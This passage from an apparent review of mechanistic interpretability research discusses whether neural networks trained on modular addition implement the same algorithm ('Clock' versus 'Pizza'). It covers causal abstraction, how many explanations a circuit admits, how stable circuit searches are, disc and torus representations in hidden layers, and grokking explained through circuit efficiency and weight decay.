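Bubble sort and merge sort return the same list for every input. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, while merge sort puts each half in order and then merges the halves. Starting from 4, 3, 2, 1, bubble sort reaches 3, 2, 1, 4 after one pass, and merge sort reaches 3, 4, 1, 2 once both halves are in order. Neither list appears in the other procedure, so the two do not share their steps. Whether they share a template depends on how we write it. "Compare items and move them until the list is in order" covers both, but "split the list in half" covers only merge sort. Geiger and colleagues also show how to abstract bubble sort into a model in which any sorted list satisfies the equations. That model leaves out the individual swaps and most of what distinguishes bubble sort from merge sort.

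*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* explains what a template is using breadth-first search, which explores a set of linked points by visiting all the neighbours of the starting point, then all of their neighbours, and so on. One program may keep track of the points with a queue and another with a linked list, so their machine code can differ significantly. The two programs share every step if the steps are the points visited, in order, but not if the steps include what is in the computer's memory. The paper compares the Clock and the Pizza to these two programs. Anyone who thinks they are more like bubble sort and merge sort will reject the comparison, and much of the dispute is about which comparison is right.

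How we classify two Clock networks that differ only in frequency depends on the frequencies and on which renamings we allow. If a single renaming of the inputs turns one network's frequencies into the other's, the two can meet even the same-circuit standard. If no single renaming does, as with Chughtai and colleagues' first and fourth seeds for modulus 113, the networks still follow the same steps when they have the same number of circles and we allow a separate renaming of the values for each circle.

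The same-steps standard becomes empty if it allows too much renaming. With a prime modulus, every sum has its own position on the circle, so the Clock's point for $a+b$ is another name for the answer. The Pizza's average is another name for the pair of inputs, ignoring their order, because any midpoint except the centre determines the two points, and the midpoint is never the centre when the modulus is odd. With unlimited renaming, "the network computes the average of two points on a circle" therefore means no more than "the network encodes its inputs".

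The last case is a network that runs a Clock and a Pizza side by side and averages their logits. Zhong and colleagues suspected that some of their networks near the border were roughly this kind of hybrid. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, prove that when a network runs two circuits in parallel and averages their outputs, both circuits are abstractions of it. The mixed network then shares an algorithm with a pure Clock and with a pure Pizza, even if those two share none with each other. So "shares an algorithm with" does not sort networks into separate groups that we could count. However, their proof compares each circuit with its own output. A test on the network's final answer would be harder to pass, because changing a value in the Clock half affects only half of the average.

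Sun and Toneva also prove that if we can choose the level of description freely, any two networks with the same outputs share an abstraction, namely the trivial algorithm that goes from input to output in one step. Saying that two networks run the same algorithm at some level therefore means only that they have the same outputs, so a useful comparison has to fix the level in advance.

### One set of networks, several counts

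Sun and Toneva built a set of networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it, four that sort the list and then check the result, and two that look for duplicates. For each procedure, they trained 100 transformers of varying size to match it under interventions, and all 600 reached at least 96% accuracy.

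The table shows the number of algorithms in this set and in the four transformers that Chughtai and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113. These counts leave out the few errors the 600 networks make and are based on the assumption that all four transformers use the Clock algorithm. The transformers' logits are evidence for that assumption but do not prove it.

| Standard | 600 networks that check lists | 4 networks that add modulo 113 |
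|---|---|---|
| Same answers | 1 | 1 |
| Same template | 2 | 1 |
| Same steps | 6 | 2 |
| Same circuit | up to 600 | 4 |

The two templates in the first set are sorting and looking for duplicates. In the second set, two networks use three circles and two use four. If each circle may have its own renaming, these networks follow two different sets of steps. If all the circles in a network must share one renaming, they follow four different sets.

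Sun and Toneva then tested whether the networks' hidden activity reflects these groups. To compare two networks, they checked whether the first network's activity was closer to the second's or to that of another network with the same procedure as the first. They counted two networks' activity as closer when a linear formula translated one into the other with less error. The score is 0 if the network with the same procedure is always closer and 1 if the two are equally likely to be closer. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high, pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one duplicate-finding network averaged 0.01. Hidden activity clearly separates the two templates, but the scores for the four sorting procedures fall between "same" and "different".

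The method also works on language models that nobody designed by hand. On the task of completing "John gave the drink to" with the right name, the score was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families.

### Several explanations of one network

So far we have assumed that each network has one correct description at each level. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They call an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets the field's criteria.

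Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it on exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true. They then searched for explanations in two ways.

- Starting from the network, they listed its sub-networks and kept those that compute XOR perfectly by themselves. For each one, they looked for every consistent way to read the units as logic gates such as AND and OR. They found 85 sub-networks with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in total.
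- Starting from the algorithm, they took two logical formulas for XOR and looked for groups of units that matched the formulas' variables with an interchange accuracy of 100%. They found 159 such matches, and both formulas had at least one.

As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the search that starts from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 with the other search. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that reproduced the output.

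These counts overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one sub-network, which use only six ways of dividing its units' activations into "on" and "off". Each of the six comes with four sets of gate labels, which differ only on combinations of values that never occur. For example, one unit receives two signals, "not both inputs are true" and "neither input is true". Some readings label this unit as the OR of the two signals and others as a copy of the first. The labels would disagree only if neither input were true while both were true. An intervention that forces this combination could tell the labels apart. The six ways of dividing activations do conflict, because they give the same unit different on/off values on the same input.

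XOR is also easy to match by luck because it has only four possible inputs, so interchange accuracy is measured on 16 pairs. Addition modulo 59 has 3,481 inputs and about 12 million pairs, which a wrong algorithm is much less likely to get right. But more inputs may not fully solve the problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extends the question to language models from three families by testing every subset of the groups of neurons that a typical explanation would report. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

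All of these explanations describe a single network with fixed weights. One network can fit several explanations, which is a separate problem from the same training data producing different networks. When two teams describe different algorithms, as happened with cosets and representations, their networks don't necessarily differ. Two networks that fit the same description aren't necessarily alike either, since each may also fit descriptions that the other doesn't.

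Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network may be satisfied with any explanation that works. They also note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. But anyone who wants to count the computations that a training set allows needs to know when two explanations describe the same computation.

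### Limits on the map

The freedom to rename values causes trouble for causal abstraction in general. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The proof needs a few conditions, chiefly that different inputs always produce different hidden states and that every output can be reached from every layer. Intuitively, a powerful map can identify the input from the hidden state and compute the algorithm's variables itself, so the test attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

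In experiments that used a flexible nonlinear map between network and algorithm, language models with random, untrained weights reached 100% interchange accuracy for an algorithm that picks the right name in a sentence, although these models cannot do the task. With linear maps, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect match. Restricting the map therefore avoids this false match, but there is no agreed way to decide how complex the map may be, and some networks may store information in ways that no linear map can find.

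*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the result to decades-old arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that loose definitions of computation are trivial because they let almost any physical system count as running almost any program. Later definitions, such as one by David Chalmers, required separate parts of the system to match separate parts of the program. The new proof applies even under that kind of requirement if the map is unrestricted.

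The descriptions of arithmetic networks are better supported here because they already use restricted maps. Nanda, Zhong and their colleagues found the circles by looking at linear directions in the embeddings, and an untrained embedding has no such circles. The restriction is still an assumption about how networks store numbers. A network and an algorithm can also agree exactly under interventions without the match showing where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

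### When the search varies and the network does not

Nobody can list every sub-network of a language model, so researchers use programs that search for a circuit, usually by removing connections that barely affect the output. Two searches of the same model can find different circuits, so when we compare the circuits of two networks, some of the difference may come from the search.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of words. The researchers divided the words into four groups from rare to common and added a mixed control group. They then searched for a circuit three times per group in each model, using fresh examples each time, which gave 75 circuits.

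Two searches using the same model and the same group of words found circuits that shared about 80% of their connections in the smallest model but only 39% in the largest. This overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Searches on different groups of words shared only one to three percentage points less. Most of the difference between the circuits found for rare and common words therefore also appears when the words stay in the same group, so low overlap alone doesn't show that the model uses different circuits for them.

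The circuits also did nearly the same job. Connections that the search found for only one group of words helped on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on that group. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their method could detect a difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, they confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts, and the method detected the difference.

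One result fits less well. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the circuits for more common words.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, varies seven choices that a researcher makes during the analysis and finds that the resulting circuits are not interchangeable in function. One study varies the example words and the other varies the analysis, so both results may be right. If so, repeating a search with new examples may be fairly harmless, but changing its settings may alter what the circuit does.

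Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a partial remedy. They run a circuit search many times on random subsets of the examples and keep a component only if it appears in a large enough share of the runs, leaving out those on which the runs disagree. For the remaining components, they guarantee that the decision would stay the same after a certain number of changes to the examples. If each run drops 90% of the examples at random and a component must appear in more than 90% of the runs, the guarantee covers up to four added, removed or replaced examples. The resulting language-model circuits had up to 80% fewer connections at the same or better accuracy. The procedure makes the output of one search method stable, but another method could still produce a different stable circuit.

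A difference between two networks is therefore informative only if it is larger than the difference between two searches of the same network. The comparison of six GPT-2 small models avoided this problem by testing every subset of the main attention heads, but it still used a cutoff, so a model counted as needing three heads may have fallen just short with two. In the arithmetic studies, researchers can test a network on the whole table and don't need to sample examples, but their results still depend on cutoffs, such as Zhong and colleagues' rule for which embeddings count as circular.

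## The case that Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

A research group based mainly at McGill University and the Montreal institute Mila has made the fullest case that the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm. In May 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that networks trained on modular addition all follow one general template, but they still allowed for "very different pizza or clock circuits" underneath it. In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues made the much stronger claim that Clock and Pizza networks also compute the same thing inside their hidden layers, and denied that the circuits differ.

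### Hidden units that add two waves

Both papers start from the number that a hidden unit receives before it applies its ReLU. According to McCracken and colleagues, a unit with frequency $f$ in the first hidden layer receives approximately

$$\cos w(a-s_A)+\cos w(b-s_B),$$

where $w = 2\pi f/n$ for the modulus $n$, and the two waves peak at $a = s_A$ and $b = s_B$. The unit's output weights follow a third wave, which peaks at the candidate answer $s_A+s_B$. With the modulus 59, a unit with peaks at 8 and 37 is most active for the sum 8 + 37 and gives its strongest support to 45. McCracken and colleagues call this a simple neuron.

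A simple neuron adds a function of $a$ to a function of $b$, and the ReLU then combines them, as in the Pizza. In a pure Clock, attention would already have multiplied the inputs, so the hidden layer would receive a wave in $a+b$. If simple neurons also describe networks with ordinary attention, then the networks that Zhong and colleagues called Clocks combine the inputs in their first hidden layer, as the Pizza does. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed gives some support to this, because its attention heads multiplied the inputs for only two of its five frequencies.

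### Approximate cosets

In the permutation groups, many hidden units sorted the elements into cosets. Addition modulo a prime has no cosets of a useful size, so McCracken and colleagues defined a looser kind. With frequency 15 and modulus 59, adding 4 to a number moves its point one position around the circle, because 15 × 4 = 60, which is 1 modulo 59. The numbers therefore run 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on around the circle. An approximate coset is an unbroken stretch of this order, such as 37, 41, 45, 49 and 53. A wave with frequency 15 that peaks at 45 is positive at 45 and at the 14 numbers on either side of it in this order, or 29 of the 59 numbers.

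McCracken and colleagues prove that each simple neuron in the first hidden layer is active only on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer, and that units in later layers respond to combinations of these approximate cosets.

### From exact remainders to approximate ones

They call their template the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the exact theorem, when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, the remainders after division by each of those numbers determine the answer.

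For example, 15 = 3 × 5, so we can add 8 and 6 modulo 15 by doing two smaller sums. Modulo 3, the inputs are 2 and 0, so the answer leaves a remainder of 2. Modulo 5, the inputs are 3 and 1, so it leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers below 15 that leave 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14. Those that leave 4 when divided by 5 are 4, 9 and 14. Only 14 is in both lists, so it is the answer. A network could do the same with two waves, since a wave with frequency 5 repeats every three numbers and a wave with frequency 3 repeats every five.

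The approximate version replaces each list of remainders with an approximate coset. The network uses a few frequencies, and for each one it has simple neurons whose peaks cover the circle. At each frequency, the answer and its neighbours on that circle get high scores. The neighbours differ from one circle to the next, so only the answer scores high on all of them.

The analogy is loose in one respect, because a remainder of 2 modulo 3 leaves five candidates exactly tied until there is more information. But with a prime modulus, a single circle already puts the right answer first, and the extra circles only increase its margin.

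McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus had suitable factors. But the networks often learned only one frequency that shared a factor with the modulus, alongside others that did not, and the hidden units behaved alike for both kinds of frequency. These findings led the researchers to an approximate version of the theorem.

### How many frequencies a network needs

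To estimate the number of frequencies, McCracken and colleagues model the score of a candidate $c$ as a sum of $m$ cosines with randomly chosen frequencies:

$$h(c)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\cos\frac{2\pi f_\ell(c-a-b)}{n}.$$

The correct answer scores $m$. With probability at least $\rho$, it beats every wrong answer by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For the modulus 59, a success probability of 0.9 and a margin parameter of 0.1, the numerator is 8.16 + 3.22 = 11.37 and the denominator is 3.45 − 1 = 2.45. Their ratio is 4.65, so a network needs at least five frequencies to meet the condition, and the correct answer then leads by more than 0.5. The required number of frequencies grows only logarithmically with $n$. For the modulus 4,999, with the same probability and margin, nine are enough.

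The derivation is heuristic because it replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak, and assumes that all circles count equally. It also uses Stirling's formula, an approximation for factorials, which makes the requirement stricter than necessary. Without Stirling's formula, four random frequencies would meet the same target with about 94% probability.

The condition is also only sufficient for random frequencies, and trained networks can work with fewer. Model A, the Pizza network from 2023, has three circles, which give a gap of about 1.06 under the cosine formula, far above the 0.3 that a margin parameter of 0.1 would require. For modulus 113, the inequality gives six frequencies, but the four transformers that Chughtai and colleagues trained used three or four.

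The bound bears little on the dispute over Clock and Pizza. The function $h(c)$ is the Clock's logit, and both algorithms finish with this scoring step. We would expect any network that separates many candidates by adding up cosines to use a logarithmic number of frequencies, however it computed the angle.

### Fits across depth, width and moduli

The stronger part of the May paper is its test of simple neurons on thousands of networks. McCracken and colleagues varied three things:

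- Depth. They trained transformers and attention-free networks with one to four hidden layers over a grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten seeds at each point. They then replaced the hidden units with fitted waves. A point on the grid passed only if all ten networks kept 100% accuracy, and a large share of the points passed.
- Width. For the modulus 59, they trained 500 one-layer networks of each design at each of four widths, from 512 to about 16,000 hidden units. Narrow networks had units with a weak second frequency. In wider networks the second frequency faded and a single wave fitted better.
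- Modulus. They trained attention-free networks on moduli from 3 to 4,999 and transformers on moduli from 7 to 4,013. In every design, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

In transformers, the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ fitted the first layer well, but some units in deeper layers also carried a wave in $a+b$, the quantity that the Clock computes. Accuracy stayed at 100% only when the fit included this term.

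Networks with a single hidden layer and no embedding table are an exception to the frequency count, because they learn all the available frequencies. Adding an embedding table or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues report that they do not know why. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes a network with neither addition, which had 1,024 hidden units and was trained on modulus 15. Each unit learned one frequency, and all seven available frequencies were about equally common. The exact remainder method would need only two of them, 3 and 5.

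The evidence from composite moduli is also mixed. Networks trained on modulus 66 preferred frequencies that share a factor with the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues count this as strong evidence for their template. They also trained attention-free networks on modulus 91 (7 × 13) from 100,000 seeds and found no preference for the 9 of 45 frequencies that share a factor with 91. They count this as strong evidence too, because networks trained on the prime modulus 89 showed the same even spread. If both results support the template, it doesn't predict which frequencies a network will prefer.

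### Discs and doughnuts

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take the simple neuron as given and ask what all the hidden units at one frequency encode together. Write $\theta_a = 2\pi f a/n$, and let a unit have the phase $\phi_L$ for $a$ and $\phi_R$ for $b$. The unit then receives

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi_L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi_R),$$

which expands to

$$\cos\phi_L\cos\theta_a-\sin\phi_L\sin\theta_a+\cos\phi_R\cos\theta_b-\sin\phi_R\sin\theta_b.$$

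Suppose the two phases are equal in every unit. With $\phi$ for their common value, the expression becomes

$$\cos\phi\,(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)-\sin\phi\,(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b).$$

The inputs now appear only in the two bracketed sums, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's average. Over all input pairs, the points given by these sums fill a disc.

If the phases are independent, the units together preserve all four coordinates, $\cos\theta_a$, $\sin\theta_a$, $\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_b$. Pairs of points on two circles form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates of $a$ to those of $b$ projects the torus onto the disc. At frequency 17, for example, the pair 8 and 37 has the torus coordinates (−0.34, 0.94, −0.53, −0.85) and the disc coordinates (−0.87, 0.09).

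Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the Clock's circle cannot occur under the conditions of their theorem. This follows from the assumption of simple neurons, because a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ never equals a wave in $a+b$. The theorem therefore adds no evidence against the Clock beyond the evidence that first-layer units are simple neurons.

#### What the trained networks contain

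They compared four designs for the modulus 59: networks with constant attention, networks with ordinary attention, and two kinds of network without attention, one that adds the two embeddings and one that concatenates them. The adding network forces the phases to agree because every hidden unit receives only the sum of the embeddings. Concatenation lets each unit weight the two inputs separately. Constant attention is close to simple addition, but the second input also has a direct route around the attention step, so the phases can differ slightly.

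With ordinary attention, nothing in the design guarantees a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the input to the hidden units, for one frequency each in Model A (the published Pizza network) and Model B (the published Clock network). In both networks, two components explained more than 99% of the variation, and the input pairs formed a disc. In a concatenating network, four components explained about 25% each, as expected for a torus.

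If a unit's two phases differ by an angle $d$, a share $\cos^2(d/2)$ of its variation lies on the disc. Model B's share of above 99% means that the phases typically differ by less than about 12°, which is under two of the 59 positions on the circle. At the frequency examined, Model B's hidden layer therefore receives something very close to the Pizza's average rather than the Clock's sum of angles.

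They then repeated the comparison on a larger sample. The main text of their paper describes 703 networks drawn from the four designs, but the appendix gives 703 for each design, which would make 2,812. For every hidden unit, they recorded the input pair that activated it most. In both attention designs, these pairs clustered near the line $a = b$, as they do when phases agree, though with some spread. In the concatenating networks, they were widely scattered.

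A separate test counted the holes in each shape. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed cavity, so counting holes distinguishes the shapes even when they are stretched or bent. Using 100 seeds for each model, with one, two or three hidden layers, the researchers found mostly discs in the first layer of the adding and attention networks and a torus in the first layer of the concatenating ones. Later layers had discs or circles.

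This test can miss a small hole. Whenever Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked an apparent disc in the logits by hand, it was a ring with a narrow opening. The component analysis is therefore better evidence for discs in the first layer, since it does not depend on finding holes.

### Where the two attention designs still differ

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured how similar the designs are using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of measurements. It is close to 0 when the sets have the same distribution and cannot exceed about 1.41. The table includes the distance between adding and concatenating networks for comparison, because those two designs are at opposite extremes.

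| Measure | Constant vs ordinary attention | Adding vs concatenating |
|---|---|---|
| Input pair at which a unit is most active | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Centre of a unit's activity | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 1.25 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.78 | 1.35 |

The top two rows are phase measures, and the bottom two are the older measures for telling a Clock from a Pizza. The gap between the two attention designs is about a tenth of the gap between the extreme designs on the phase measures, about a sixth on distance irrelevance, and more than half on gradient symmetricity. The appendix calls the 0.78 a "very strong difference" but concludes that the attention designs are very close to each other under all metrics.

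All of these differences are statistically significant, even the smallest. Significance alone is weak evidence against the group's conclusion, because the tests on phases sampled 20,000 points from each design, enough to detect trivial differences. The size of the distance matters more. A large distance means that two sets of scores overlap little, which can happen even when only a narrow gap separates two tight clusters. That is an unlikely explanation for the 0.78, because the scores of the ordinary-attention networks spread over a wide range.

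The phases cannot explain the gap in gradient symmetricity, because the two designs have nearly identical phases. This counts against the argument by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues that the older measures merely detect whether a network's phases differ. The phases describe the input to the hidden layer, while gradient symmetricity measures how each embedding affects the logits through attention, and ordinary attention changes its weights when an embedding changes.

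The paper gives a partial explanation. Some first-layer units in ordinary-attention networks carry a wave in $a+b$ in addition to the two separate waves. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention in these networks as a weak nonlinear layer, too weak to turn every unit into a Clock unit. In the appendix they conclude that attention networks are "far from vector addition", although in the main text they identify the first layer of these networks with the disc of vector addition.

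*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a workshop abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, gives a more moderate description. It reports that both attention designs contain Pizza-like units in the first layer and Clock-like waves in later layers and in the logits. This fits what Yip and colleagues found in constant-attention networks, where the hidden layer doubled angles as a Pizza does but the complete logits looked like a Clock's.

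The comparison has two limitations. The researchers sorted networks by attention design, whereas Zhong and colleagues sorted them by their scores and had found that ordinary attention can produce either type. The two attention designs also had different learning rates and weight decays, so some of the measured differences may come from these settings. The disc in the published Model B avoids both problems because Zhong and colleagues had classified that network as a Clock. It is the best single piece of evidence in the paper, although it covers only one of the network's circles.

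### How much the template rules out

A description that covers every network is valuable only if some conceivable network would fail to fit it. The approximate coset rules out little, because its definition allows a stretch of any length, up to the whole circle, and any single wave is positive on a stretch of its own circle. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that every sinusoidal function satisfies their theorem. Saying that units are active on approximate cosets therefore adds nothing to saying that each unit responds to one wave.

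The claim about waves could have been false, since a network might have memorised the table, or placed the numbers on a line, added them and subtracted 59 whenever the total reached 59. The task also does not force each unit to use a single frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, describes a network with one ReLU unit, trained without weight decay, that does not settle on a single frequency. About a quarter of the runs of attention-free networks for the modulus 91 contained units that mixed several multiples of one frequency. In the network that McCracken and colleagues examined, deleting all such units in a group hardly affected accuracy.

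The template rules out much less among networks that do use waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) contains a proof that a network of simple neurons solves addition modulo any odd prime, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of units grows. The proof lets each unit have any nonzero frequency, so even a network with only one frequency would work. Each unit has independent random phases for $a$ and $b$, and its output phase is their sum. Averaging over the phases shows why this works, since a unit at frequency $k$ contributes

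$$\frac{4}{3\pi^2}\cos w(a+b-c), \quad\text{with } w = 2\pi k/n,$$

on average, which is about 0.135 times the Clock's logit.

This average does not depend on $a-b$, so a torus network has none of the Pizza's weak spots. Torus networks therefore produce Clock-like logits without multiplying their inputs in an attention layer. This explains why attention-free networks that concatenated their inputs had very high distance irrelevance in the 2023 results.

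It also weakens the claim that the difference between disc and torus is unimportant. Projecting the torus onto the disc discards information and creates the weak spots that Zhong and colleagues used to tell a Pizza from a Clock. The two kinds of network may also tend to learn different sets of frequencies. Constant-attention networks often keep both a frequency and its double, which covers the weak spots. In the attention-free networks for the modulus 91, which concatenate their inputs, learning frequency 2 made frequencies 1 and 4 less likely. We would expect this if a torus network has no weak spots to cover, although nobody has compared the two designs directly on this.

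### Networks without clean circles

Zhong and colleagues set aside most of their networks because the embeddings did not form clean circles. McCracken and colleagues say they can explain these irregular embeddings. In a network for modulus 91, they plotted pairs of principal components of the embedding. Two components with frequency 35 formed a circle. A component with frequency 35 plotted against one with frequency 8 formed a looping curve, although each component was an ordinary wave. On this account, the strange curves appear when a component of one circle is plotted against a component of another.

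The explanation accounts for the plots but not for why some networks failed the circularity test. That test compares each component with its own best-fitting wave and ignores how components pair up, so a network with one clean wave per component would pass. The excluded networks must have components that are not single waves, perhaps because they blend two circles, but McCracken and colleagues do not show this.

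Their fits to hidden units are more useful here, because they selected networks for accuracy without requiring clean circles in the embedding. They also included networks with up to four layers, where about nine in ten of Zhong and colleagues' networks had failed the test. Waves could replace the hidden units over much of the grid without any loss of accuracy, so many networks with untidy embeddings probably still compute with waves. The training settings differed from those of 2023, so this is indirect evidence about the networks that Zhong and colleagues excluded.

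### How later work has treated the claim

Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and later papers have not generally adopted the view that the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm. In 2026, both *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* and Memana still described them as qualitatively different mechanisms, but only as background, without arguing against the two papers from the McGill group.

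*Grokking Can Be Steered*, from November 2026, tests directly for the Pizza in networks with two hidden layers and no attention. The Clock and Pizza formulas each explain 81% of the variance in artificial logits made from the other, so the paper uses two sharper checks. Adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula improved the fit by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every run of the main comparison. The paper concludes that none of its networks used the Pizza and that all of them shared one algorithm based on waves.

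These networks weigh the two inputs separately, so the torus account predicts the same scores. The Clock formula explained only 57% of the variance in the logits under the researchers' standard training method, and the remainder varied across seeds. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues would expect a torus in the first layer of these networks, while the 2023 scheme would classify them as Clocks. The measurements fit both descriptions, which differ in whether they classify a network by its first hidden layer or by its logits.

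## Solutions that agree on the training data and differ on new inputs

Two networks that get every cell of an addition table right give the same answer on every input, even if one uses the Clock algorithm and the other uses the Pizza algorithm. When the training examples cover only some of the possible inputs, two networks can agree on every example and still give different answers elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues' main network trained on about 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs for the modulus 113, which left out about 8,940 pairs. Each of those pairs could be assigned any of 113 answers, so there are more than $10^{18,000}$ ways to complete the table, and addition is only one of them.

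Networks of this kind can also memorise tables that follow no rule. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trained one-layer transformers on randomly chosen answers to study memorisation by itself. They point out that there are at least two ways to memorise: a network may store each pair separately, or it may give $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$ the same answer. With 30% of the addition table in the training set, the second kind of network would get about 30% of the unseen pairs right without computing any sums, because the training set contains their mirror images.

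### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues used the mechanism they had reverse engineered to build two measures that distinguish a network that has memorised its examples from one that adds. For each candidate answer, the network's logits form a 113 × 113 grid with one value per pair of inputs $a$ and $b$. A Fourier transform rewrites this grid as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$. The fully trained network uses five frequencies. At each frequency $w$, four products such as $\cos wa\cos wb$ make up $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$, so the general method uses 20 components of the grid.

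Restricted loss is the network's loss when the researchers keep only those 20 components and a constant. It measures how well the network would do with the general method alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when they delete only the five key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so this deletion should barely affect a network that memorises but greatly raise the loss of one that adds.

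Nanda and colleagues used these measures to separate the stages of training. During memorisation, excluded loss fell along with training loss while restricted loss stayed high, so the network was answering its training examples without the five frequencies. As the general method developed, training loss stayed flat, but excluded loss climbed and restricted loss began to fall. The network still answered the training examples correctly, but it now depended on the waves at those frequencies. With four other seeds, memorisation took about as long, but the later stages came at different times.

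Chughtai and colleagues found the same sequence in networks trained on group multiplication, which suggests that it isn't specific to addition. But both measures depend on knowing in advance what the network will learn. According to a review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also tried deleting each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the largest resulting loss, which doesn't require knowing which five the network will keep. This gave broadly similar curves, though it still assumes that the network will end up using waves. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the sudden improvement would happen.

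Splitting the logits this way is also imprecise. On a training example, both memorisation and the general method raise the correct logit, so some of the memorised contribution appears in the wave components. Varma and colleagues, who used a similar split, warn that it tends to overstate the general method and understate memorisation.

### Why the cheaper circuit wins

Varma and colleagues explain the change from memorising to adding by the cost of each solution in weights. Training with weight decay minimises roughly

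$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}$ is the loss on the training examples, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights and $\alpha$ is the strength of the decay. Larger logits make the network more confident in its correct answers, which lowers the first term, but they need larger weights, which raise the second. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If a network contains both a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one, it can shift weight from the first to the second and keep the same logits at a lower cost. The total loss therefore goes on falling after the network has fitted every example.

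The delay before test accuracy rises also requires that the general circuit take longer to learn. In a simulation with two ready-made circuits whose strengths could vary, test loss fell late when the general circuit was more efficient but slower to learn. Test loss never fell when the general circuit was less efficient, and it fell along with training loss when both circuits developed at the same speed.

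Memorising requires larger weights as the number of examples grows, while adding does not. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorising requires smaller weights than adding. To check this, Varma and colleagues compared networks trained on random answers, which can only memorise, with networks that had learned the wave method. For logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the weights of the networks using the wave method did not depend on dataset size.

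The account led to two predictions that nobody had tested:

- **Ungrokking.** The researchers trained networks on the full table and then continued on a small subset of it. Every remaining example was still a correct sum, and the networks still answered all of them correctly. But if the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero. The size at which this happened hardly depended on the strength of the weight decay, as they had predicted.
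- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient and might coexist. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six ended with clearly intermediate test accuracy, 83% in one case. Another run, with 1,532 examples, stayed near 55% for ten million passes and then rose to 100%.

Ungrokking is strong evidence for the account because the network moved away from addition without training on any new examples. Removing examples was enough to make a lookup table the more efficient solution.

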